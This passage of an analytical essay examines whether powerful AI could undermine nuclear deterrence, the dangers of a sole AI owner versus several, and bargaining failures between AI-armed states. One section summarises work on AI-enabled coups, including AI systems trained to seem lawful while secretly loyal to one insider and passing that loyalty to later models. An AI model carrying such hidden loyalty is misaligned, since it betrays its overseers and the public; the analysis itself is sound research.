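The threat of retaliation deters only attackers who would regard retaliation as a serious loss. It would not deter the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Terrorists who value their lives may also be undeterred if they have no territory to bomb, and a ruler who expects to die in a revolution has little more to lose from a foreign missile.

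Fearon worries more about such attackers than about an AI-armed great power conquering its rivals. He thinks that if AI enabled anyone to design and release a deadly infectious pathogen, "more than one of 8 billion humans" would obviously try. He is somewhat less concerned about states, which have populations to protect and other states to fear.

Foreign rivals do little to protect an owner's citizens, and the threat of retaliation can even make those citizens worse off. North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States from invading, which also protects the Kim family from anyone abroad who might want to rescue its subjects.

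Automation might make some rulers harder to deter. In the discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that leaders who are safe in bunkers and no longer need civilians to run the economy may take greater risks with civilian lives. L in the formula would then shrink, even though just as many people would die. This is speculation about a future economy, but governments already differ greatly in how much they fear losing their own citizens.

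### Whether AI could make retaliation impossible

The argument so far assumes that victims can retaliate. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks that research done with AI could make it practical for a state to disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons at once and so gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He expects it to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's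 defeated its army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost tens of thousands. Others quoted by Amadori and colleagues compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But neither the Iraqis nor the Aztecs had a nuclear deterrent, so these wars don't show whether a technological lead can overcome one.

Fearon takes the opposite view. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the stronger side was usually safe. Nuclear weapons removed that protection. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet invading it would be extremely dangerous. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to enable either a first strike that destroys nearly all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

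Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar conclusion. They discussed the possible methods in detail in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

To find a defender's submarines, an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help the attacker by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the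 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to looking for these trucks in satellite images. Even an approximate location helps an attacker, who can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, including decoy trucks, netting over roads and driving faster. Winter-Levy stresses that a state can use these countermeasures even if its AI is worse than its rival's.

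Missile defence is difficult because a missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and decoys usually cost less than the interceptors needed to deal with them. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that destroying one North Korean missile shortly after launch would take more than 1,600 interceptors in space, because most would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. A state facing a perfect shield could still smuggle a bomb into a city or send one by sea. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo intended to travel thousands of miles.

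**Command systems.** An attacker could try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to help, and the hardest to assess. The US command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground. Fearon recommends isolating these systems from outside networks much more strictly. Even a fully successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch a response if its leaders were killed.

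The best argument against a disarming strike is that so much has to go right the first time. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 50 submarines, launchers and other targets, and has a 99.9% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has a 95% chance of destroying them all, which leaves r at about 5%, five times the limit in the first example. It would need a success rate of 99.98% per target to bring r down to 1%. No one can rehearse the attack on the real targets, so no leader could know the true success rate, however much confidence the AI system assigned to its prediction.

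An attacker might not need to destroy all of an enemy's weapons, however. Some strategists think the ability to destroy most of them in a strike would be worth having, because losing two cities is so much better than losing twenty. If such a strike cut L from 1,000 to 100, the limit on r would rise from 1% to 9%. A partly effective missile shield would also help, because it would only have to stop the few surviving missiles. According to Winter-Levy, most academics reject this reasoning because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States, but US policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way.

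### How large a lead would be enough

Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders could adapt quickly enough. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to respond to each new threat, but major weapons take years to build. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI advanced by decades in a few months, an attacker might be able to act before its rivals adapted. Winter-Levy concedes that this could create dangerous windows of opportunity, especially if the breakthrough is in analysing intelligence that a state already collects. Rivals might not notice such a breakthrough, whereas building millions of ocean sensors would be much harder to hide.

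Fearon objects that if we can imagine a superintelligence doing anything physics allows, no policy could protect anyone and there is little left to discuss. He prefers to start with what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a general's private coin toss. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be real even if people struggle to imagine it. Both points seem right. Fearon's limits make a reliable disarming strike look very difficult, but nobody can rule out a method that human strategists have not thought of.

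Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether anyone will get far enough ahead to dominate. If capability came in numbered levels, being one level ahead might not be enough, and an owner might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. Rivals can also steal the leader's model, copy its behaviour by collecting its answers, or sabotage its data centres. At the present pace of progress, a lead of about three months over the best Chinese open-weight model gives far too little time to build the sensors and weapons that a disarming strike would require.

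A decisive advantage over everyone also requires defeating the hardest target. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China would use its own AI industry to protect its roughly 600 warheads. Russia has many more warheads but little AI, so the post predicts that its deterrent would protect it only for a time. States with small arsenals are more vulnerable still. More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, but Fearon's argument does not apply to the others, and an owner could dominate them with a much smaller lead.

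Fear of losing the ability to retaliate can be dangerous even if nobody ever loses it, because states may respond by giving junior officers authority to launch or letting machines make more of the decisions. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states to be less likely to adopt AI in such dangerous ways when they are confident that their forces would survive a first strike.

### What the spread of nuclear weapons shows

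The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had a very similar debate about nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Waltz argued that the slow spread of these weapons would make war less likely. He reasoned that the destruction a nuclear war would cause is so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful, and that a small arsenal is enough to deter an attacker, who can never be sure of destroying all of it.

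Sagan replied, most fully in his 1995 book with Waltz, that organisations rather than rational states control nuclear weapons. Military officers tend to favour striking first and may neglect to protect their own forces. Senior American officers advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and the US Air Force planned to keep bombers at overseas bases where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Sagan expected some new nuclear states, with weaker civilian control over the army, to do worse.

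The conflict between India and Pakistan offers some evidence for both men's views. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and seized mountain positions near Kargil, starting a war that killed about a thousand people or more. Waltz's supporters can note that India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line and that the war stayed small. But Pakistan's generals started it even though India could retaliate with nuclear weapons, perhaps because they believed their own nuclear weapons would prevent a full-scale Indian response. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are sure neither will risk a nuclear war, they may feel safer fighting a small conventional war.

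Robert Rauchhaus tested these ideas statistically in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He compared pairs of states, year by year, according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. War was far less likely when both had them, though these pairs still got into lesser conflicts, as the paradox would predict. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were more likely than when neither did.

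Earlier results had implied that pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, a suspiciously large number. Standard statistical methods can produce such estimates when one group contains almost no wars. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference in the risk of war when both states had nuclear weapons. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars. Bell and Miller thought the extra low-level conflict probably arose because states pursue wider interests after they acquire nuclear weapons.

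Their result doesn't show that deterrence fails, because with so few nuclear rivals, a study could miss even a large effect. Nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and many of these, such as Britain and France, have no reason to fight. The absence of a nuclear war is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war between Washington and Moscow had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, there would still have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

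For AI, the findings about unequal pairs may matter more than those about equal pairs. Both studies found more conflict when only one side had nuclear weapons, although their findings on war differed. AI owners are unlikely to reach a given capability on the same day, so one would probably be ahead for a time before several became evenly matched.

### Poison gas

Gas warfare is another test, because some states could retaliate in kind and others could not. Germany and the Western Allies both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, yet neither used it against the other on the battlefield. In May 1942 Churchill promised to use gas against military targets throughout Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany also had tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked, but German leaders feared that the Allies had discovered it too. Fearon cites the political scientist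 James Morrow, who emphasises mutual deterrence in explaining this restraint.

States have used chemical weapons against enemies with little or no ability to retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, against an army that had neither gas of its own nor adequate masks. Japan used gas repeatedly in China but almost never against American or British forces. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, when Iran had little or no ability to reply in kind. Italy and Iraq used these weapons even though they had joined the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty that banned the use of chemical weapons.

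The pattern fits deterrence well, but other factors may explain part of it. Gas is awkward for a fast-moving army, which may have to advance through the area it has just poisoned, and many German officers disliked it. Moral revulsion is a poor explanation for Germany's restraint, since the Nazi state murdered huge numbers of defenceless people with gas in its extermination camps.

The ability to retaliate does not always prevent gas attacks or stop them once they begin. In the First World War, Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Britain replied with gas that September, and both sides went on using it until 1918. Fear of retaliation also cannot be the only restraint, since the United States used no lethal gas in Vietnam, although North Vietnam could not have replied in kind.

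In all these wars the victims knew who had attacked them. Churchill could threaten Germany because everyone would have known whose shells had released the gas. An owner who can use AI to spread a disease or shut down a hospital system without being identified has much less reason to take such a threat seriously.

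## What a sole owner could do without fear of retaliation

Italy could gas Ethiopian soldiers in 1935 because nobody was likely to gas Italians in return. A sole owner of powerful AI could attack anyone in the world with as little fear of retaliation. Researchers dispute whether anyone could get that far ahead, but if someone did, something other than fear of retaliation would have to restrain them.

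### The argument from impunity

By the formula for deterrence, an attack pays when the chance of retaliation, r, is below G/(G + L). For an unchecked owner, r is close to zero, so even a small gain G is enough. The only remaining costs come from inside. Let M stand for how much the owner minds doing the harm, and C for the trouble it expects from its own people, such as mutiny, mass resignations or a lost election. A sole owner then attacks when:

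G > M + C

The case against unipolar control has three premises: a sole owner faces no outside punishment, its restraint therefore depends entirely on M and C, and both can fail or shrink after it has won. The first two follow almost directly from the definition of unipolar control, so most of the disagreement is about the third.

An owner's motives may be bad from the start, because people who badly want power over others compete hardest for the positions that offer it. Motives can also get worse. A ruler who doesn't need voters, allies or suppliers has fewer daily reasons to consider their interests than a president who depends on them, and probably hears less criticism. Even a decent owner will have successors, and if each leader has a 95% chance of never abusing the monopoly, the chance that ten leaders in a row never abuse it is only about 60%.

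Outsiders have sometimes stopped mass killings when restraints inside a country failed. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of perhaps 1.7 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people between 1975 and 1979, and no one inside the country managed to stop them. Vietnam's army overthrew them, mainly because they had been raiding Vietnamese villages. If powerful AI had a sole owner, no foreign army could overthrow that owner to stop a mass killing.

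How much a sole owner of powerful AI would lose by neglecting or killing people depends on how much it needs their labour. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson argued that roving bandits steal everything they can, since the next gang will take whatever they leave. A bandit who settles down and monopolises theft does better by taking a share each year and protecting his victims, so that they keep producing. A sole AI owner would likewise lose by killing people whose work enriches it, but it would lose much less if AI systems and robots did most of the work.

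The impunity argument applies mainly to gain, one of the four motives for destructive use. It also applies to the owner's own malice, but much less to fear.

### The case for one owner

Unipolar control looks best on the issue of fear. As long as its lead is secure, a sole owner has no rival to fear or race against, so it can take extra months to test its systems and guard them against theft.

A sole owner could also deny dangerous capabilities to everyone else. It could refuse to sell a model that designs pathogens, monitor how customers use weaker models, and shut down any laboratory that tried to build its own. These measures deal with malice among the general population, which retaliation cannot deter. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" may include thousands of people, but AI would be of little use to them if its only owner refused to serve them.

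Supporters can therefore reply to the impunity argument that the harm a sole owner might do has to be weighed against the harm its policing would prevent. Suppose that with many owners the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and that a sole owner's policing would cut this to 0.1%. Unipolar control is then safer as long as the chance that the owner itself causes an equally large catastrophe is below 0.9% a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The comparison also leaves out what happens after a catastrophe. People who survive a terrorist attack can change the rules to prevent another, whereas the subjects of an unchecked owner may never be able to replace it.

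The policing reply depends on the assumptions that the owner can keep its monopoly, can detect people who evade its rules and will use its powers only to protect. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, since a surveillance system that can find everyone building a pathogen can also find everyone organising a protest.

Most targets of a sole owner's threats would probably give in, but some would not. The political scientist Todd Sechser argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that weak states often resist very strong ones because they expect one concession to lead to further demands.

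Which argument is more persuasive depends largely on who seems most likely to cause mass death. Retaliation can deter ambitious governments, so someone who worries mostly about them should want several owners. There is more reason to accept a single owner if the main worry is small groups with engineered viruses, provided that the owner's own people can still restrain it.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

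Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, the plotters against Gorbachev had tanks in Moscow, but members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament acted slowly and reluctantly. Lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within hours.

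This check often fails. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989 and went to prison for it. Other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the check altogether. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state could deploy military and government AI systems that openly obey one person. Once drones have replaced enough soldiers and software has replaced enough officials, too few people are left whose refusal would matter.
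- Someone inside an AI company could train systems that appear to obey the law but are secretly loyal to that person. If those systems help to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. The army might then buy and deploy them without knowing whom they serve.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons, hack military networks and spread propaganda. It would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff, none of whom would leak the plan.

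To illustrate with invented numbers how much the first route could matter, suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 59%. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join the side that looks likely to win, so their decisions are far from independent. That makes outcomes less predictable, but the plotters still benefit from having fewer people to persuade.

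AI could also strengthen the check, because a military system that reliably refused illegal orders might be harder to intimidate than a conscript. Davidson and colleagues recommend building systems this way. But the system's reliability would depend on who can retrain it and who decides what is legal. A president who controls both could turn a fleet of drones against parliament with one software update, whereas an army officer would have to win over each unit.

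Control by a state is very different from control by a faction that has seized the state's only system. If a democracy were the sole owner, foreigners would face an unchecked power, but its judges, legislators and officers could still refuse to take part in an atrocity, and its voters could remove the government. After a successful AI-enabled coup, no one at home or abroad could check the faction's power. The faction would have no foreign rivals to fear, but it would have more to fear at home than an elected government, because it would know that someone could seize the system from it in turn. It might kill officials and officers merely because they were in a position to try.

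### One Western project or several

A faction has an easier task if there is only one system to seize. This is a central worry in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. The merged project would have a monopoly within the West, but it would not give anyone unipolar control of the world because China would still have its own systems.

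The effect of a merger on racing is unclear. Western companies would stop racing one another, but teams within the merged project might still compete, and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. Companies also sometimes compete to look safer, by publishing safety research or exposing flaws in one another's systems, and a merger would end this.

Merging all the West's computing power could also lengthen its lead over China, which would give it more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own companies or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause.

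The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have far more resources than any one company has now, and no Western competitor with the expertise to notice and expose wrongdoing. It would lose the commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay much closer attention to one project than to five. Forethought concludes that all this would make a coup easier to prepare and secret loyalties easier to hide.

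Designers could try to compensate by having the project train models and license many companies to adapt and sell them, or by legally forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A monopoly that stopped sharing its models would break a rule, but it wouldn't lose customers to competitors as an ordinary company does when it stops selling good products. By then it may also be powerful enough to change the rule.

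A merged project would have fewer security systems that can fail and could use the government's best protection against theft. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, so foreign spies would try harder and sooner to steal from it. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive.

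The paper tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because the added concentration of power is large and the benefits are doubtful. It stresses how uncertain this is, and suggests that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

One reply is that having more projects creates more chances for a dangerous mistake. Suppose each project's leaders have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a model able to design pathogens is safe to sell. With one project, the chance of such a sale is 10%, but with five that decide independently, the chance of at least one sale is 41%, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Requiring every project to get approval from one public body would reduce the number of independent decisions without merging the companies. Forethought suggests something similar for training much more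 capable models.

Having more projects also multiplies the chances of a coup attempt, but the other projects can help defeat it. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of containing a group that attempts a coup. With one project, if half of attempts succeed, the risk of a successful coup is 1%. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt is almost 10%, but if rivals' AI helps the government defeat 95% of attempts, the risk of a successful coup is about 0.5%. Five projects are safer in this example as long as they cut an attempt's chance of success to less than a fifth of what it would be with one. Rivals cannot undo the sale of a model that helps someone release a virus, so the case for several projects is stronger against coups than against the spread of dangerous capabilities.

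Another reply is that several companies may offer less protection than they seem to. If the US government can take control of all of them in an emergency, a president planning a coup would face five chief executives instead of one, but all five might comply. A single public project watched by determined legislators could be easier to oversee than five secretive companies. Forethought accepts that a merger adds less danger if power would become concentrated anyway, and that someone who thinks the spread of world-ending weapons is much more likely than a dictatorship could reach the opposite conclusion.

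### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It used two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by most estimates. It has not used one in war since.

The atomic bombings fit the impunity argument, since Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the American nuclear monopoly alone does not explain them. American aircraft had already killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945 with ordinary incendiary bombs.

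President Truman did not weigh the matter as a calculating owner would, either. Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, argues that Truman mostly left existing plans alone, probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city full of civilians, and did not know that a second bomb would follow within days. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls this the book's most provocative argument. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered the atomic bombing to stop and told his cabinet he was horrified at killing "all those kids". If Wellerstein is right, a sole owner's subordinates can commit an atrocity that the owner does not understand, and the owner's conscience is a restraint only when the owner has accurate information.

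Several officers and officials wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found that in a classified memo Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In a report to the government, General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy who builds a force meant to destroy America has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first is defence. An official board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reached a similar view in December 1947. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to the White House, they marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman's attention and did not argue against them.

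Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war, and later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Calls for one continued after the Soviet test. In 1950 the Air Force removed Anderson from his post for publicly recommending a preventive war, and Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". TIME's *Background For War* reported that Truman then silenced official discussion, although the public kept discussing it.

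One explanation for American restraint is that its nuclear monopoly was weak. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that in 1947 the air command responsible for nuclear attack had only 22 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs. A war plan from that year called for 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, seven of them on Moscow, but some crews would not have had enough fuel to return. The planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 there were barely 50. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) lists different counts, with 32 warheads for 1947 and 110 for 1948. The Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 divisions in Europe against fewer than 20 Western ones. In 1949 an official study concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and might only make the population more determined to fight.

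In 1945–49 the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it could have overrun much of Western Europe, so L in the deterrence formula was still large. This makes the period a poor test of true impunity. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* does not count the United States of those years as an unrivalled power, because Soviet land forces balanced its strength.

Weakness does not fully explain American restraint. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders pressed Truman for control of the bombs. He refused at a secret meeting, telling them that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He had little reason to feign conscience in private. Wellerstein thinks Truman's personal horror at this killing was a major reason Nagasaki was the last nuclear attack. Ross notes that the book covers 1945–50 more quickly than Hiroshima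 or the Korean War, so its evidence is thinner for most of the monopoly.

Civilian custody of the bombs was an internal check that reinforced Truman's views. The Atomic Energy Commission held them, so a general could not simply order a crew to load one. In 1951 Truman transferred a small number to the military. According to Ross, Wellerstein sees this as part of an unspoken bargain in which Truman gained military support for dismissing General Douglas MacArthur, whose talk and conduct in Korea had alarmed him. If Truman had given the military earlier and fuller control, the bomb's history might have been far more destructive.

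The monopoly therefore gives some support to both sides. For four years, a sole owner refrained from using the bomb against a hostile rival that it knew was building its own. But its restraint depended heavily on one man's conscience and on rules that he chose to defend. Someone else in the same office could have accepted the proposal that the Joint Chiefs had marked.

Restraint would mostly be less likely under a monopoly on powerful AI than it was under the American monopoly on atomic bombs. Bombs were scarce and could do little except destroy cities, which made them a crude way to achieve most goals. An AI owner could run thousands of copies of a system and choose much more selective harm, such as shutting down one ministry's computers or tracking one party's members. Bombs were also almost useless for controlling Americans, whereas AI could help a government police its own citizens. A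 nuclear attack needed scientists, assembly teams and aircrews, any of whom could refuse, while an attack using AI might depend on fewer people. AI might encourage restraint in one respect, because someone who can win without killing civilians has less reason to destroy a city.

### American dominance after 1991

The period after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no equal, provides a longer test. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that this arrangement was durable and peaceful. No other state could hope to win a contest for leadership, so none would start one. The United States could also calm regional disputes, because everyone knew that whichever side it supported would win. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States might withdraw from the world.

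Monteiro replied in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. It had fought over Kuwait and Kosovo, and in Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's total time at war. To compare periods, he counted "great-power years", one for each year that each great power existed. The last column below divides his counts of wars by calendar years instead.

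| Period | Great-power years spent at war | Wars per 100 great-power years | Wars per 100 calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, multipolar | 18% | 4.2 | 25 |
| 1946–1989, bipolar | 16% | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1990–2011, unipolar | 59% | 18.2 | 18 |

Unipolarity is by far the most warlike arrangement by Monteiro's measure, which shows how often a typical great power fights. The last column shows how often a new war involving a great power begins, counted by calendar years. These wars began most often under multipolarity and least often under bipolarity. The unipolar row rests on only one country and four wars, so a single US decision about going to war could change either figure greatly.

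Monteiro attributes this to weak states losing their protectors. During the Cold War, a small country threatened by one superpower could turn to the other. Without that option, a state that distrusts the dominant power must submit or arm itself, and if it starts to arm, the dominant power may attack to stop it. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that "we don't have a patron anymore" and said none of it would have happened if the Soviets had still been Iraq's patron.

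Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, praised Monteiro's theory but rejected his claim that unipolarity is not peaceful. He argued that the world was more peaceful than at any time since the modern system of states emerged in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed or the chance that any individual dies in organised violence. He called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". He added that well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from the long campaigns against insurgents in those two countries, which a theory about relations between states does not obviously explain.

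The two men measure different harms. Wohlforth is right that a world without great-power war avoids the worst of them, since the two world wars killed tens of millions of people. Monteiro's figures are more relevant to how a dominant state treats those who cannot retaliate, and they suggest that it attacks them fairly often. The United States fought Iraq, Yugoslavia and Afghanistan, none of which had nuclear weapons. It did not invade North Korea, which acquired them during this period, although North Korea's artillery near Seoul was already a deterrent.

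By Bales's test, the United States was never unchecked in these years, and Monteiro uses "minor powers" only for states that could not deter it. With a true AI monopoly, every other state would be a minor power. An owner with enough AI systems could also watch more regions at once than the United States could. Monteiro points out that the Kargil War between India and Pakistan began while Washington was busy with Kosovo. This wider attention strengthens the policing reply, but it also makes the owner harder to escape.

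The United States also lost soldiers, money and public support in its wars. Wohlforth hoped that an "Iraq syndrome" would make it more cautious, much as the wars in Korea and Vietnam had turned it towards proxy wars and covert operations. An owner that fought with AI-controlled machines would lose fewer of its own people, so it might become cautious more slowly or not at all.

Monteiro's theory also does not cover a power so dominant that it controls the foreign policy of every other state. There might be very few wars under such an owner, because nobody would think resistance worthwhile. War statistics would then look excellent even if the owner were imprisoning or killing its opponents in every country.

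## How disputes among several owners turn into attacks and carried-out threats

A sole owner might have few disputes, because nobody would think resistance worthwhile. Several owners will have many disputes with each other, over territory, trade or what each may do with its AI. A dispute doesn't have to lead to an attack, since two sides that would both lose from a fight should prefer to settle. But governments have fought wars they knew would be ruinous, and some of their reasons would also apply to owners of powerful AI.

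### Why a settlement should always be possible

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two states that have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives it a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning works for any odds. Let p be side A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B, as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share, x, falls in this range:

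p − a < x < p + b

The range of bargains that both sides prefer to war has width a + b, the sum of their costs of fighting. Such a bargain exists as long as war costs the two sides anything, and the range widens as those costs rise. A government may be right that a war would bring it more than it would cost, but that does not explain why it fights, because it could have got as good a result by settling and avoided the cost.

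Fearon assumes that neither side seeks risk for its own sake and that the two can divide whatever they are arguing about. Some prizes are hard to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over who should be king of Spain, a position only one candidate could hold. Control of a single dominant AI system might be similarly hard to split. Fearon thinks states can usually get around this problem with payments or concessions on other matters, and AI owners could share a system's income or require joint consent for its use.

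### When both sides overrate their AI

Two sides can fail to reach a bargain if both expect to win a fight. Suppose two governments want the same strait, which is worth 100 to each. Each has AI that could disable the other's navy, and a fight would do each of them damage worth 20. Their systems are equally good, but neither government knows this.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning | What a fight seems worth to each side | Shares for one side that both would accept |
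|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 65% | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| 80% | 60 | None |

In the last row each government insists on at least 60 out of 100, so no split satisfies both. Bargaining fails when the two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100% by more than their combined losses from fighting. Those losses are 40% of the prize here, so two equally confident governments would each have to put their chances above 70%. If AI-controlled weapons cut the losses to 5 each, anything above 55% would be enough, so even slight overconfidence could lead to war.

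If two governments each expect to win a war, they cannot both be right, and each ought to wonder why its rival is so confident. Fearon points out that they could in principle share what they know, agree on how a war would probably go, and settle. They don't, because each can gain by misleading the other. A weak government exaggerates its strength to get a better deal, while a strong one may hide its methods so that they still work if war comes.

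Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Most historians believe Japan would have accepted a compromise, but it had no good way to convince Russia that it had overestimated its chances. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and solid proof of Japan's strength would have helped them prepare.

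An AI owner could easily find itself in Japan's position. If its AI discovers a flaw in a rival's missile-warning network, the owner cannot demonstrate the flaw without giving the rival a chance to repair it. But if the owner keeps quiet, the rival will overestimate its own chances of winning and refuse a deal it would have accepted had it known about the flaw.

Governments also misjudge how much a rival cares. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia would have given them whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days before that warning. Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly he backed Austria. He also avoided asking Britain directly what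 it would do, because he feared the question would make Germany look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests this may be why Britain did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many rivals bluff and hide information without fighting, and Gartzke compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, nobody could reliably predict which dispute between AI owners would end in an attack, even if the general danger were clear.

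Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes this as the greater danger when states compete to build superintelligence.

### Brinkmanship

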